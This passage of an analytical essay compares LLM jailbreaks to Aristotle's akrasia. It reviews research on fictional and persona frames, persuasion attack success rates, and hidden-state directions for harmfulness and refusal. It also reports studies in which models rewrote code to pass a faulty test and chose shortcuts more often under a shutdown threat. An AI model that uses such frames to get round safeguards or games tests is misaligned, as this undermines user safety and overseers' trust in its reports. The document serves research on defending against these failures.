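Some redescriptions lead to a bad act without producing akrasia. In Book III, chapter 1 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle lists the circumstances a person might be ignorant of, including what he is doing, whom he is doing it to, what instrument he is using and what the result will be. His examples include Merope, who mistook her son for an enemy, and a person who gives someone a medicine to save his life but kills him with it.

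In Book III, Aristotle says that someone who acts because of this kind of ignorance, and regrets the act, acts involuntarily and receives pity and pardon. If the person feels no regret, Aristotle calls the act "not voluntary" instead. He does not extend the excuse to ignorance of the universal premise, for which we blame people.

Akratic acts are different because appetite causes them. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to call acts done from appetite involuntary, since animals and children would then never act voluntarily. Nobody has misled the akratic person about the cake. Unlike the self-indulgent person, he does not believe he should always pursue the pleasure of the moment, "but pursues it all the same" (Book VII, trans. F. H. Peters).

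This contrast is less clear if the akratic person is also ignorant, as he is on most readings of VII.3. Aristotle deals with this by distinguishing between acting *because of* ignorance and acting *in* ignorance. Merope acts because of her ignorance. A man who is drunk or in a rage acts in ignorance, since he does not know what he is doing, but the drink or anger causes both his act and his ignorance.

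Suppose a user falsely tells a model that he runs a course on recognising fraud, and nothing in the conversation contradicts him. The model writes a sample message and he sends it to a pensioner. The model is in much the same position as the person who gave the fatal medicine. It was wrong about what its act was for, and paying closer attention to the request would not have corrected the error. This is a case of deception, and calling it akrasia would be misleading. (People have also used false purposes against AI agents that can act on real computer systems, as a later section describes.)

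The story is harder to classify because the user can make the request without lying. Aristotle also gives the example of a man who thinks a pointed spear has a button on it, a cap that makes it safe for practice. A fictional frame similarly makes a fraudulent message that would work look harmless. But the man might have had no chance to inspect the point, whereas the model wrote the message and may be able to judge how well it would work. If the model has that information, uses it in deciding what to write, and complies because training has given it a strong tendency to satisfy users, its case is closer to temptation than to deception.

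Researchers could tell a deceived model from a tempted one by giving it reliable information about the user's real purpose. A deceived model should then refuse. A tempted model already has this information, so repeating it should make less difference. The test is imperfect because a reminder can also prompt a model to use knowledge it already had, as a friend's remark would for Vrinda. Regret would not distinguish the cases, because akratic people also regret what they did.

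### How well frames work on current models

Developers publish results for jailbreaks in general, so it is hard to judge how well any one frame works. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the greater robustness to new training techniques and says that it extends to longer interactions.

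Anthropic's recent results are more mixed. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. NeuralTrust, a security company, concludes from the Opus 5 card that the model is more susceptible to requests presented as fiction, role-play or mock-ups. None of these figures measures the effect of one kind of frame, such as fiction, separately from the others.

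Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, groups appeals to authority, role-play and hypotheticals together as "persuasion", so the results do not isolate the effect of role-play. An attacking model rewrote each of 7,826 harmful requests once, without seeing how the target responded. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Persuasion succeeded in 3.00 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 0.42 per cent against Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent against the newer Fable 5.1. For criminal and economic requests, the category that includes fraud, the rates were 4.9, 0.5 and 15.7 per cent, in the same order.

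Part of the difference between the Fable models may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. He considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. The rates also exclude the effect of the filters and monitoring around a deployed model. The study had no attack family made up of plain requests, so it does not measure how much the frames added.

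A model can also score well by declining to answer. Fable 5 answered only 56.1 per cent of the prompts in the two attack families that Franco ran against all three models. When he counted only answered prompts, persuasion attacks still had very different success rates, at 3.07 per cent against Opus 4.8, 0.69 per cent against Fable 5 and 9.50 per cent against Fable 5.1. The same adjustment brought the rates much closer together for attacks that searched for a successful prompt by revising it after each response. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to framing.

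Franco tried fixed templates, including role-play, encyclopedia-style framing, codes, ciphers and other standard tricks. They succeeded in 0.17 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5. He did not run them against Fable 5.1. Perhaps developers have trained their models to recognise well-known frames, but new ones can still work. Comparing the templates with the persuasive rewrites cannot establish this, because they also differ in other ways.

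Franco also read a sample of Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion, drawn from those that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied what the request had asked for. In one, the model declined on the grounds that the behaviour would be emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". It had classified the content correctly, then redescribed it as a warning. A missing particular premise does not easily explain this answer, unless the model can call the behaviour abuse without knowing that it is, as Aristotle's drunk man can recite Empedocles' verses without understanding them.

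## Whether the frame leaves the principle in place

According to the hypothesis, a model that writes the swindler's message into a story still has the principle "do not help anyone commit fraud" and gets only the particular premise wrong. A refusal in a conversation without the frame doesn't establish this, because the frame might bring in another rule that outweighs the principle, or give the model a character with different principles.

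### Signs of an intact principle

If the frame leaves a model's principle in place, the model should still state the principle when asked. It should also refuse a plain request for fraud in the same conversation and, if asked about the framed request, say that it is wrong.

Stating the principle is the weakest of these signs, as Aristotle's comparison with actors suggests. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models written dilemmas about work, each with an honest option and a shortcut, and coding tasks where the models could actually take a shortcut. Each coding task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. GPT-5.6 Sol chose no shortcuts in 200 dilemmas, but in 103 of 120 coding runs it changed its program to satisfy the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet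 5.5 also chose no shortcuts in the dilemmas, and they never cheated on the coding tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the coding tasks gave conflicting instructions and the dilemmas did not.

A plain request is a better test because the model has to act on the principle, but the request must come while the frame is still in place. If the model refuses to write a fraudulent message for the user but writes one for a character a moment later, the principle is working in that conversation and the difference lies in how the model treats the story.

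Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did something similar with facts. They replayed to Google's Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma then answered 95 per cent of general questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent without the conversation. On questions about chakras, its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero. When a user instead told Gemma to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, its accuracy on general questions fell to 12 per cent. If moral principles behave like facts, a frame that only redescribes one request should work like the chakra conversation, changing answers about that request but not about plain cases. A frame that replaces the principle should change answers about plain cases too.

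Asking the model whether the framed request is wrong gives a less clear result. If it answers yes, it can apply the principle to the story, at least once someone has raised the question. If it answers no, it may have lost the principle, or it may have kept it but failed to class the story as help with fraud. A model that answers yes may still not refuse the request, since some reasoning models label a request unsafe and then comply.

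### A competing rule

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that many jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims sometimes conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that the model could refuse only by going strongly against its training to predict text and follow instructions.

One family of attacks told the model to begin its answer with words that sounded like agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is then unlikely, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text the model learned from. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22 per cent of 32 requests under this attack, but only 6 per cent when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another family told the model not to use the usual phrases of refusal, and succeeded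 on 25 per cent of requests. When Wei and colleagues reversed those rules, so that the prompt invited the model to apologise, no attack succeeded. They also place role-play under competing objectives, since a role-play prompt often contains long instructions for playing the character and specifies how its answers begin.

This resembles Aristotle's rival syllogisms only in that an instruction about opening words, like "this is sweet", does not in itself conflict with the rule it helps to defeat. But "follow the user's instructions" prescribes an action, whereas Aristotle's inviting syllogism needs appetite to produce the act. The tendency to continue a text in the most likely way is closer to appetite, because it pushes the model towards an answer without giving a reason for it.

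Competing objectives cannot fully explain why a frame works. A plain request for fraud is also an instruction, so the rule to follow instructions already conflicts with the rule against fraud before the user adds a story, and the model refuses. The story must somehow change which rule the model follows. Perhaps a refusal is an unlikely continuation in the middle of a story, as it is after an agreeable opening. Or the story may keep the rule against fraud from applying at all.

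Wei and colleagues allow for this with a second kind of failure, mismatched generalization, in which a model can answer a kind of request that its safety training never covered. This may also have happened with the requests rewritten as tales and theological debates. Most of the paper's examples are codes and unusual formats, but fraud inside a story could be another. The model would then have gone wrong about the particular premise, as the hypothesis predicts.

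Their evidence for either kind of failure was indirect, because they could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in two small open models. Some components promote continuing the text and others promote refusing, and altering either group changes how often a jailbreak works. But the jailbreak they studied depends on where an instruction sits in the prompt, not on a story or role.

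Other measurements suggest that no single account covers every jailbreak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which a rival rule could explain. But it also reports that persuasion sometimes reverses the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) finds that a well-known role-play prompt suppresses refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact.

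The coding tasks test a rival rule more directly. The original instructions told the model to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti later added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, and kept the statement about acceptance. Before this change, five of the seven models had cheated, in 88 per cent of the matching runs. With the added sentence, no model cheated in 280 runs.

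The models had usually noticed the problem before. In 97 per cent of the cheating runs, both judge models found that the reasoning recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. This supports the prediction for a rival rule, that conduct will change with the rule's weight even when the description of the case stays the same. However, besides ranking two instructions, the added sentence included an instruction to leave the faulty test failing and explain why, which amounts to supplying the conclusion of the syllogism. A stricter experiment would state only the priority. For the fraud request, it would tell the model that avoiding harm matters more than completing a story, without mentioning what the story contains.

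### A persona with principles of its own

Role-play could also replace the principle itself. The role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues took from a website for sharing jailbreaks are templates that can hold almost any request. One succeeded on 75 per cent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 97 per cent with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a template like this, the model grants undisguised requests for harm while it plays the character, as we would expect from the table in the second section if the principle has changed. But a model could do the same if it kept the rule "no AI assistant may help anyone commit fraud" and lost track of being the assistant.

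Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless request placed in the same roles. Apparently it had learned to refuse the role itself, so its resistance does not show that it could tell harmful role-play from harmless role-play.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured how much a persona changes the moral views a model expresses. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people. The questionnaire has 30 items covering harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong (half the items) or how far they agree with a moral statement (the other half).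 Fifteen models answered each item ten times in each of 100 personas, giving 30,000 answers per model.

Moral robustness, R, measures how consistently a model answers within a role. It equals 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten answers for each persona and item, averaged over all personas and items. Susceptibility, S, measures how much the answers depend on the role. It is the standard deviation of the personas' mean answers to an item, averaged over the 30 items.

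Robustness measures how consistently a model answers when it repeats the same role, not how well it resists a persona. It ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility, which measures how much a model's answers move from role to role, varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a susceptibility of 0.75 and DeepSeek V3 one of 0.70, so their answers moved about as much between roles, even though Claude gave nearly the same answer each time it played the same role. Across the 15 models, the two scores had almost no correlation (r = −0.03).

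Some personas changed the answers a lot. Averaged across models, concern for authority rose from 2.55 without a persona to 4.58 in one role, and concern about harm fell from 4.11 to 2.91 in another. Costa and colleagues chose these personas to illustrate large changes. They suggest that Claude is consistent because it represents more exactly how each persona reasons about morality, not because it can resist personas. This explanation is speculative, but it shows why we cannot tell from the scores whether a principle has changed. The models were asked to answer as a persona, and a model that did this well would give the persona's answers whatever its own principles were.

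The dilemmas in Ozer and Nti's study came closer to a choice of action. In one, the model could take a shortcut by marking a failing test as skipped to make a report look clean. In another, the shortcut was to use computing capacity reserved for a different team. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700.

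DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus gave nearly all of these answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice in its 200 dilemmas and the other four models never did, so the average across the seven models describes none of them well. For most of them, the instruction to imagine human impulses did not change the choice. In the human role, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25 per cent of dilemmas without pressure and 65 per cent under a threat of shutdown.

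The human role may still have affected the reasons behind honest choices. GPT-5.6 Sol gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 honest answers in that role. DeepSeek based 17 of its honest answers mainly on the risk of being caught or damaging its standing, and Qwen based 36 of its answers on the same concerns. A character who avoids fraud only because he might be caught has a different principle from one who thinks it wrong, even though neither commits it. But the judges did not classify the reasons the models gave when answering as themselves, so the role may not have caused the difference in reasons.

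Answers that chose the shortcut contained an average of 3.23 excuses, such as necessity or a lack of responsibility, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The study took its list of excuses from the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who held that offenders mostly accept the norms they break and use excuses to suspend them. On that view, the excuses suggest that the principle is still present. They could equally be part of the performance, because a convincing portrayal of a stressed person who cheats would include them whether or not the model itself is akratic.

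### Telling a portrayal from a changed principle

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models stand by what they say in character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical figures or types, such as Darwin, then had it assert things the character would have believed but that are now known to be false. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model defended these false claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true claims from the same era. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

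Deeper training can produce more commitment. Emergent misalignment is a broad worsening of a model's behaviour after training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. A version of Llama with emergent misalignment defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. It also reasoned from them in 82 per cent of follow-up questions, compared with 34.5 per cent for the historical characters. A model's fluency in a role is therefore poor evidence of how much the role has changed in the model. These were mostly factual beliefs, and a moral principle might not behave similarly.

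The decisions a model makes as a character in a story are another possible test. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared characters' choices in simulated story worlds with the choices the same model made without the persona. Some characters described their personas accurately in interviews but then made the same decisions as the model without the persona. How well a character expressed its traits had almost no relation to how much the persona changed its decisions. But when a persona called for crossing a line, the character usually crossed it. This happened at 79 to 87 per cent of such points with five of the models and 64 per cent with GPT. A character written as a swindler is supposed to swindle, so this doesn't show that the model would help a real swindler.

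An experiment on principles would need to question both the character and the assistant. Researchers could have a model play a swindler who sees nothing wrong with fraud and record his moral views, then ask the same model, without the role, to predict what such a man would say. If the answers matched, accurate portrayal would be enough to explain them. During the role-play, the user could also step outside the story and ask the assistant for a fraudulent message to send to a real person. A refusal would show that the assistant had not adopted the swindler's principles. If the model complied, researchers could remind it that it was still the assistant and ask again. A refusal after the reminder would suggest that the model had lost track of whether the assistant or the character was acting, while continued compliance would be much better evidence that the principle itself had changed.

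## Measuring recognition of harm apart from refusal

A jailbroken model writes the same fraudulent message whether it missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. Developers of open models publish the parameters, so researchers can also examine the calculations that produced the message. They look for harm recognition and the refusal signal separately, then measure how a jailbreak affects each.

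### Directions and projections

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model computes each hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the last token of a request holds information about the whole request.

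Researchers treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. If harmful requests tend to lie in one part of that space and harmless ones in another, the line from the harmless group to the harmful group gives a direction for harmfulness. The usual way to find it is the difference of means. Researchers average the hidden states of many harmful requests to get μ_harmful, do the same with harmless requests to get μ_harmless, and calculate:

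v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The projection of a hidden state h onto v is h · v, calculated by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. It measures how far h lies along the direction of v.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two harmful requests are at (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones are at (1, 1) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the harmful mean onto v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and that of the harmless mean is 2. A new request at (3, 4) has a projection of 5, which is slightly closer to 7 than to 2.

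Now suppose the refusal direction is (0.8, −0.6). It is at right angles to v, so a request can move along one direction without moving along the other. A plain request at (5, 5) has a projection of 7 on the harmfulness direction and 1 on the refusal direction. If a frame moves the request to (2.6, 6.8), the harmfulness projection stays at 7 but the refusal projection falls to −2. We would expect this pattern if the conclusion were missing rather than the particular premise.

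Some studies instead use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A high projection onto the direction shows only that a signal accompanies harmful requests. To test whether the model uses that signal, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden states as it reads a harmless request. If the model then treats the request as harmful, the direction has a causal role.

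### Two signals at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues looked for the two signals in three open models: Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. In the input to these models, a few formatting markers follow each request to show where it ends and the answer begins. Earlier studies had mostly taken hidden states from the last marker, but Zhao and colleagues also took them from the last token of the request. The hidden states at both positions can reflect the whole request, but the models' refusals depended partly on the markers, which suggested that the signal to refuse might form only there.

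Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so ordinary cases cannot show whether a position represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined the models' mistakes. These were harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. They calculated one centre for harmful requests that the model had refused and another for harmless requests that it had accepted, then checked which centre the mistakes lay nearer to.

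At the last token of the request, the hidden states in all three models grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the models accepted were mostly closer to the centre of the harmful group, and harmless requests that they refused were mostly closer to the centre of the harmless group. At the last marker, the hidden states grouped instead by whether the model refused. So when the models refused harmless requests, they had, on average, represented them as harmless a few tokens earlier.

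In Llama 2, many accepted harmful requests still had a positive harmfulness score, but some did not. The refused harmful requests came from two collections. The models refused almost everything in those, so the accepted harmful requests came partly from a third collection. The two groups may therefore have differed in subject matter as well as in how the models treated them.

The two directions were nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and steering it along the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models base refusals on the harmfulness signal but that this signal is sometimes not enough to make them refuse.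 If so, restoring a model's recognition of harm might not restore its refusal, even when a missing particular premise was part of the problem.

### A question that reverses the answers

A model that refuses more after steering may have changed its judgement of the request, or it may only have become more likely to produce words of refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request called for a word of agreement and a harmless one for a word of refusal.

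Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. So although both directions had caused refusals, the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about the request, while the refusal direction seems mainly to change which words it produces.

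However, the comparison was uneven. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the entire input because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. Adding the refusal direction right up to the answer pushes the model towards "No", which could hide a change in its judgement. So the evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the judgement is stronger than the evidence that the refusal direction does not. The small models also sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request, so the researchers had to find wording that worked for each model.

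Whether a request could cause harm is mostly a question about its content. Llama 3 was instead asked whether *complying* with the request would be harmful, which is closer to a judgement about the act. Steering had similar effects with both wordings, so the same signal may contribute to both judgements, at least when nothing disguises the request.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. When they subtracted the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests in that category, Qwen2 classified all of them as harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning had this effect on only 32 per cent of them. Similarly,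 in the practical syllogism, "this is fraud" and "this is a threat" are different particular premises that lead to the same conclusion, "avoid this".

### Which signal each attack weakens

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals in three kinds of successful jailbreak. The first added strings of meaningless characters, and the second put the request into a template, such as one that assigns the model a persona. Both mainly weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. The third was persuasion, which rewords the request to make compliance seem reasonable, for example by presenting it as a hypothetical educational exercise, and some of these prompts registered as harmless.

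How often this happened depended on the model. The researchers used the harmfulness signal as a detector, after adding some accepted harmful requests to the examples that defined it. Among the persuasive prompts that had worked on each model, it flagged 41.6 per cent as harmful in Llama 2, 65 per cent in Llama 3 and 75 per cent in Qwen2. It flagged every template prompt in the two Llama models but only 53.5 per cent in Qwen2, and at least 91 per cent of the meaningless strings in every model. So the same kind of frame can interfere with recognition of harm more in one model than in another.

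In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues made similar measurements in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the directions. They compared an attack that assigns a persona, one in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, and one that disguises the request as computer code. They also found a second pair of directions for harmfulness and refusal by averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The harmfulness direction ran from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the refusal direction ran from harmful answers to refusals.

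In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* reports these patterns:

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal while reading | Refusal signal before answering | Signals while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Both low |
| Persona | High | Suppressed | Both high |
| Repeated rewriting | Negative | Active | Both high |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Harmfulness moderate, refusal weak |

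The persona attack matches the prediction that the model still recognizes harm while the refusal signal falls. The code attack matches the prediction for a missing particular premise. However, code disguises the request rather than reframing it, and the model may have failed to decipher the request before it began to answer.

These results fit the earlier suggestion that role-play affects the rule's agent term and a stated purpose affects its object term. The persona left recognition of harm intact, while persuasion sometimes removed it. But neither study measured a signal for "I am an AI assistant", and a persona template usually contains much more than a persona, so the controlled study of role-play in the next section is useful.

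Under both the persona and the rewriting, the two signals of recognition became strong again as the model wrote its answer, but it still gave harmful help. Chua and colleagues think the signals come too late to change an answer the model has already begun. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about agreeable openings.

Moss's akratic woman loses her knowledge before she acts, whereas a model given a rewritten request recognises the harm only once it starts writing its answer. It is as if the person giving the fatal medicine realised what it was halfway through the dose and kept pouring. The act would start in ignorance and end as something more like akrasia.

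This comparison has three limitations. The high values during the answer come from the token with the strongest signal for each kind of prompt, so they show how high the signal rose but not how long it lasted. In Qwen 2.5, the two directions in the answer had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at one late layer, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so they partly measured the same thing. The harmfulness direction came from comparing harmful texts with harmless ones, so it might detect a text's resemblance to harmful writing rather than the model's judgement of its own act.

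### Rewritten requests and the active refusal signal

Repeated rewriting fits none of the four predictions. The model no longer represents the request as harmful, which is what we would expect if the particular premise were missing, but the refusal signal is active and the model complies anyway. If that signal causes refusals, the attack should fail. Chua and colleagues say that all three attacks commit the model to complying before it can refuse. That could explain why signals during the answer have no effect, but here the refusal signal is active before the answer begins. They also say that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but their own result for rewriting contradicts this.

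The signal may have been stronger than for a harmless request but still too weak to produce a refusal. The study does not establish how strong it would have to be.

It is also possible that the direction reflects something other than refusal, because a difference of means captures everything that distinguishes one group of prompts from the other, including topic and tone. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-related material, which would explain why they register as even less harmful than ordinary harmless requests. Refusals often discuss safety too, so this resemblance might raise the refusal signal without making the model more likely to refuse.

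Alternatively, the model may normally refuse only when both signals are present. That would explain why it complies both when the persona leaves it with only the harmfulness signal and when rewriting leaves it with only the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they made Llama 3 refuse every harmless request by adding the refusal direction alone. But steering can push a signal well beyond its natural range, so that result may not show how the model normally decides. Researchers could test the explanation by strengthening the harmfulness signal in rewritten requests. If the model then refused, that would be strong evidence that the missing recognition had mattered.

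The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5. Chua and colleagues plotted one layer, where persona and rewritten prompts both had moderate to high values for both signals. But they report that, across the layers as a whole, rewriting pushed the harmfulness signal below zero in both models.

Rewriting is also an imperfect example of redescription, because a model that repeatedly rewrites a request may change what the request asks for. Part of the drop in harmfulness could then be accurate, because the rewritten request is less harmful. The strong harmfulness signal in the answers suggests that this doesn't explain the whole drop, but a better experiment would keep the requested text fixed and change only the frame.

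### One mechanism or several

Two other studies link successful jailbreaks to a loss of recognition more generally. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in four open models. They reduced the models' hidden states to the two dimensions along which the harmful and harmless prompts varied most, then measured how far each other group lay from the centre of the harmless prompts. In Llama 2 7B, successful jailbreaks lay closer to that centre than failed ones. Plain harmful requests were 85.0 units away, compared with 37.5 for rewritten requests that failed and 28.9 for those that succeeded. Jailbreaks that used meaningless strings were 72.6 units away when they failed and 45.5 when they succeeded.

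Within each kind of attack, successful prompts lay nearer the harmless ones than failed prompts did. But failed rewrites lay nearer than successful strings, so closeness to harmless prompts alone cannot determine whether an attack succeeds. Some of the rewrites may have failed because the model gave an unrelated answer, which Lin and colleagues counted as a failure. Gemma 7B, which barely separated harmful from harmless prompts, was an exception. Its successful rewrites lay slightly farther from the harmless centre than its failed ones.

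Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm. They also extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make very different classes less effective. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may share a mechanism, and propose reduced perception of harm as a candidate. If they are right, the missing particular premise could explain most jailbreaks, including many that use no frame.

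Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of the input mainly encodes refusal, and they list an earlier version of Ball's study among those that measure harmfulness there. Jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless prompts at that token simply because the model is about to accept both. Lin and colleagues also used the last token, so their distances may partly reflect acceptance as well.

A single direction can succeed against many attacks even if they work in different ways, because it could disrupt something they all depend on. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) offers evidence for several mechanisms, based on 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods. Its probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether an attempt will succeed, were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on but transferred only selectively to other kinds. Probes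 that could capture more complicated patterns than a single direction also had larger and more reliable effects when used to intervene in the model. A difference of means would miss such patterns.

*JailbreakLens* (2024) links changes in perceived harmfulness to particular circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that work together. Across five models and seven kinds of jailbreak, the models' representation of harm shifted along with the activity of these circuits, and the study tracked both throughout the answer. This consistency suggests some shared machinery, but the correlation doesn't establish whether the circuits caused the change in perceived harm, and different attacks could affect the same circuits by different routes. On present evidence, it is safer to ask which signal a particular frame weakens in a particular model than to look for one explanation of all jailbreaks.

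### From a signal to a belief

Most of these experiments used small models. Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger ones, and describe their work as proof that a separate harmfulness signal exists rather than a full account of how models represent harm. Chua and colleagues found related directions in five families of models, but the families differed in how much they separated harmfulness from refusal before answering. The team tested larger models mainly to evaluate a training method, and could not test closed models. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, but none of the models in these studies does.

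The directions also come largely from blatant requests, which makes a low reading hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues tested the Qwen2 version of their detector on harmful text from another source, it caught between 20 and 51 per cent, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples of the relevant kind, about 50 in one case, raised this to between 83 and 95 per cent. Qwen2 had evidently represented much of this harm in a form that the original direction missed. Likewise, if a fraud inside a story registers as harmless, the model may have recognised it in a form that a direction based on plain requests for fraud misses.

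A high reading is also ambiguous, but it reflects more than alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about killing the lights. Zhao and colleagues tested harmless requests with such words that the models had wrongly refused, and the detector classified between 78.5 and 100 per cent of them as harmless. The question about harm also shows that the signal can influence what a model says about a request, as well as whether the model refuses it. In Agolli's terms, the information is available to the model's judgements, not merely recoverable by a researcher.

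Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score a "belief", but it is narrower than the particular premise. The score measures whether a request resembles known harmful requests, while the premise is that this user, in this request, is asking for help to commit fraud. To separate the two, researchers could ask for the same scam message in two prompts, one for a bank's training course and one to send to a pensioner. If the score were equally high for both, it would be tracking the content of the message rather than the act of helping with fraud.

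## What role-play changes inside a model

A jailbreak template usually changes several things at once, so the persona result in *HARC* does not show which part of the prompt suppressed the refusal signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, broke role-play prompts into parts to find out. They left the harmful request undisguised, wrote the surrounding text themselves, and measured how each part of that text affected the model's answers and hidden states.

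### Matched requests in four settings

The study used two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400). For each request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful aim. For the message that tricks the pensioner, a counterpart might be a genuine letter from her bank about her savings. This matching reduces a weakness of earlier studies, whose harmful and harmless prompts often differed in subject as well as in harmfulness. However, nobody independently checked the counterparts, and in AdvBench one was still harmful and another was garbled.

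Both versions of each request went into four frames: an academic analysis of threats, a military intelligence briefing, an exercise in which security staff imitate an attacker, and a historical case study. Each frame has a persona with an assignment, a scenario that introduces the request as part of the work, and closing instructions that set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The frames combine role-play with a professional purpose and are not stories in the ordinary sense, so results from them apply to fiction only by analogy.

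The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, all open and fairly small. Without a frame, they refused between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With a frame, the refusal rate fell to between 0 and 10.4 per cent, averaged over the four frames.

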